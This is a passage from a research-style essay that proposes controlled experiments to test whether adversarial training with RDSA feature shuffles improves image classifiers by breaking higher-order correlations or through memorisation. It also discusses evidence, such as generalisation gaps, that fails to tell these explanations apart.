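The last test addresses the claim about RDSA directly. Every network trains on the same original inputs plus an equal number of added ones, for the same number of updates. Only the source of the added inputs changes:

- shuffles that fool the network, as in RDSA;
- random shuffles of the same number of features, whether or not they fool it;
- shuffles that keep pairwise correlations;
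- random noise with the same average change per feature;
- real inputs left over from the reduction of the training set.

To shuffle the data while keeping pairwise correlations, the experimenter draws a full set of values from a Gaussian with the class's correlation matrix, then replaces each value with the one of the same rank in that feature's real distribution within the class. This preserves the marginals, nearly preserves the pairwise correlations, and removes most higher-order structure. The random shuffle used as a control should also draw from each class's own marginals, so that the two shuffles differ only in their correlations.

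Shuffles that keep pairwise correlations should work about as well as shuffles that break all correlations if the gain comes from breaking higher-order ones, and less well if it comes from breaking pairwise ones. Comparing RDSA with random shuffles would show whether the attack's search for mistakes matters. If the network benefits by memorising training examples, small amounts of noise should help more than shuffling most features, because the noisy input still resembles a real example.

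The main confound is that heavily shuffled inputs may no longer fit their labels. Varying the number of shuffled features would reveal this.

Training with noise is also an imperfect control, because it can itself improve robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it did little against FGSM, but *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) reports that it gave real robustness at low noise levels. The benefit was comparable to that of randomised smoothing, a defence that combines a network's answers on many noisy copies of an input. The experiment should therefore include several noise levels.

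Neither Flek and colleagues nor the competition winners compared filtered shuffles with random ones. This test would probably need the least compute of the five, since Flek and colleagues' largest network has only about 112,000 weights.

### Evidence that does not discriminate

A small gap between training and test accuracy means that the network memorises little on average, but it doesn't show that the network uses correlations. A linear classifier that has learned to use one strong feature can have no gap and still use no correlations. Schmidt and colleagues found a fairly small gap on MNIST, with robust test accuracy around 90%, while on CIFAR-10 robust test accuracy was 47%, about 50 points below training accuracy. It would be wrong to conclude from these gaps that correlations produce the gain on MNIST and memorisation produces it on CIFAR-10.

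A large robust generalisation gap does not show that memorising helps. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that the gap grows as the training budget rises from 0 to 8/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 also improves over much of that range, so the gap and robust accuracy can rise together without one causing the other.

Success on random labels doesn't discriminate either, because it brings no gain on test inputs whose cause one could look for.

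A changed correlation matrix is even less direct evidence, because it describes the altered inputs and not the network. RDSA would change the matrix just as much if the network ignored the altered inputs. To test what the network has learned, an experimenter could use the edits of Belrose and colleagues, which give images of one class the means and covariances of another. If adversarial training shifts a network towards higher-order correlations, the adversarially trained network should assign the edited images to the second class less often than a standard network does. The experimenter would also have to check, for example by applying random changes of the same size, that the adversarially trained network wasn't just less sensitive to edits of any kind.
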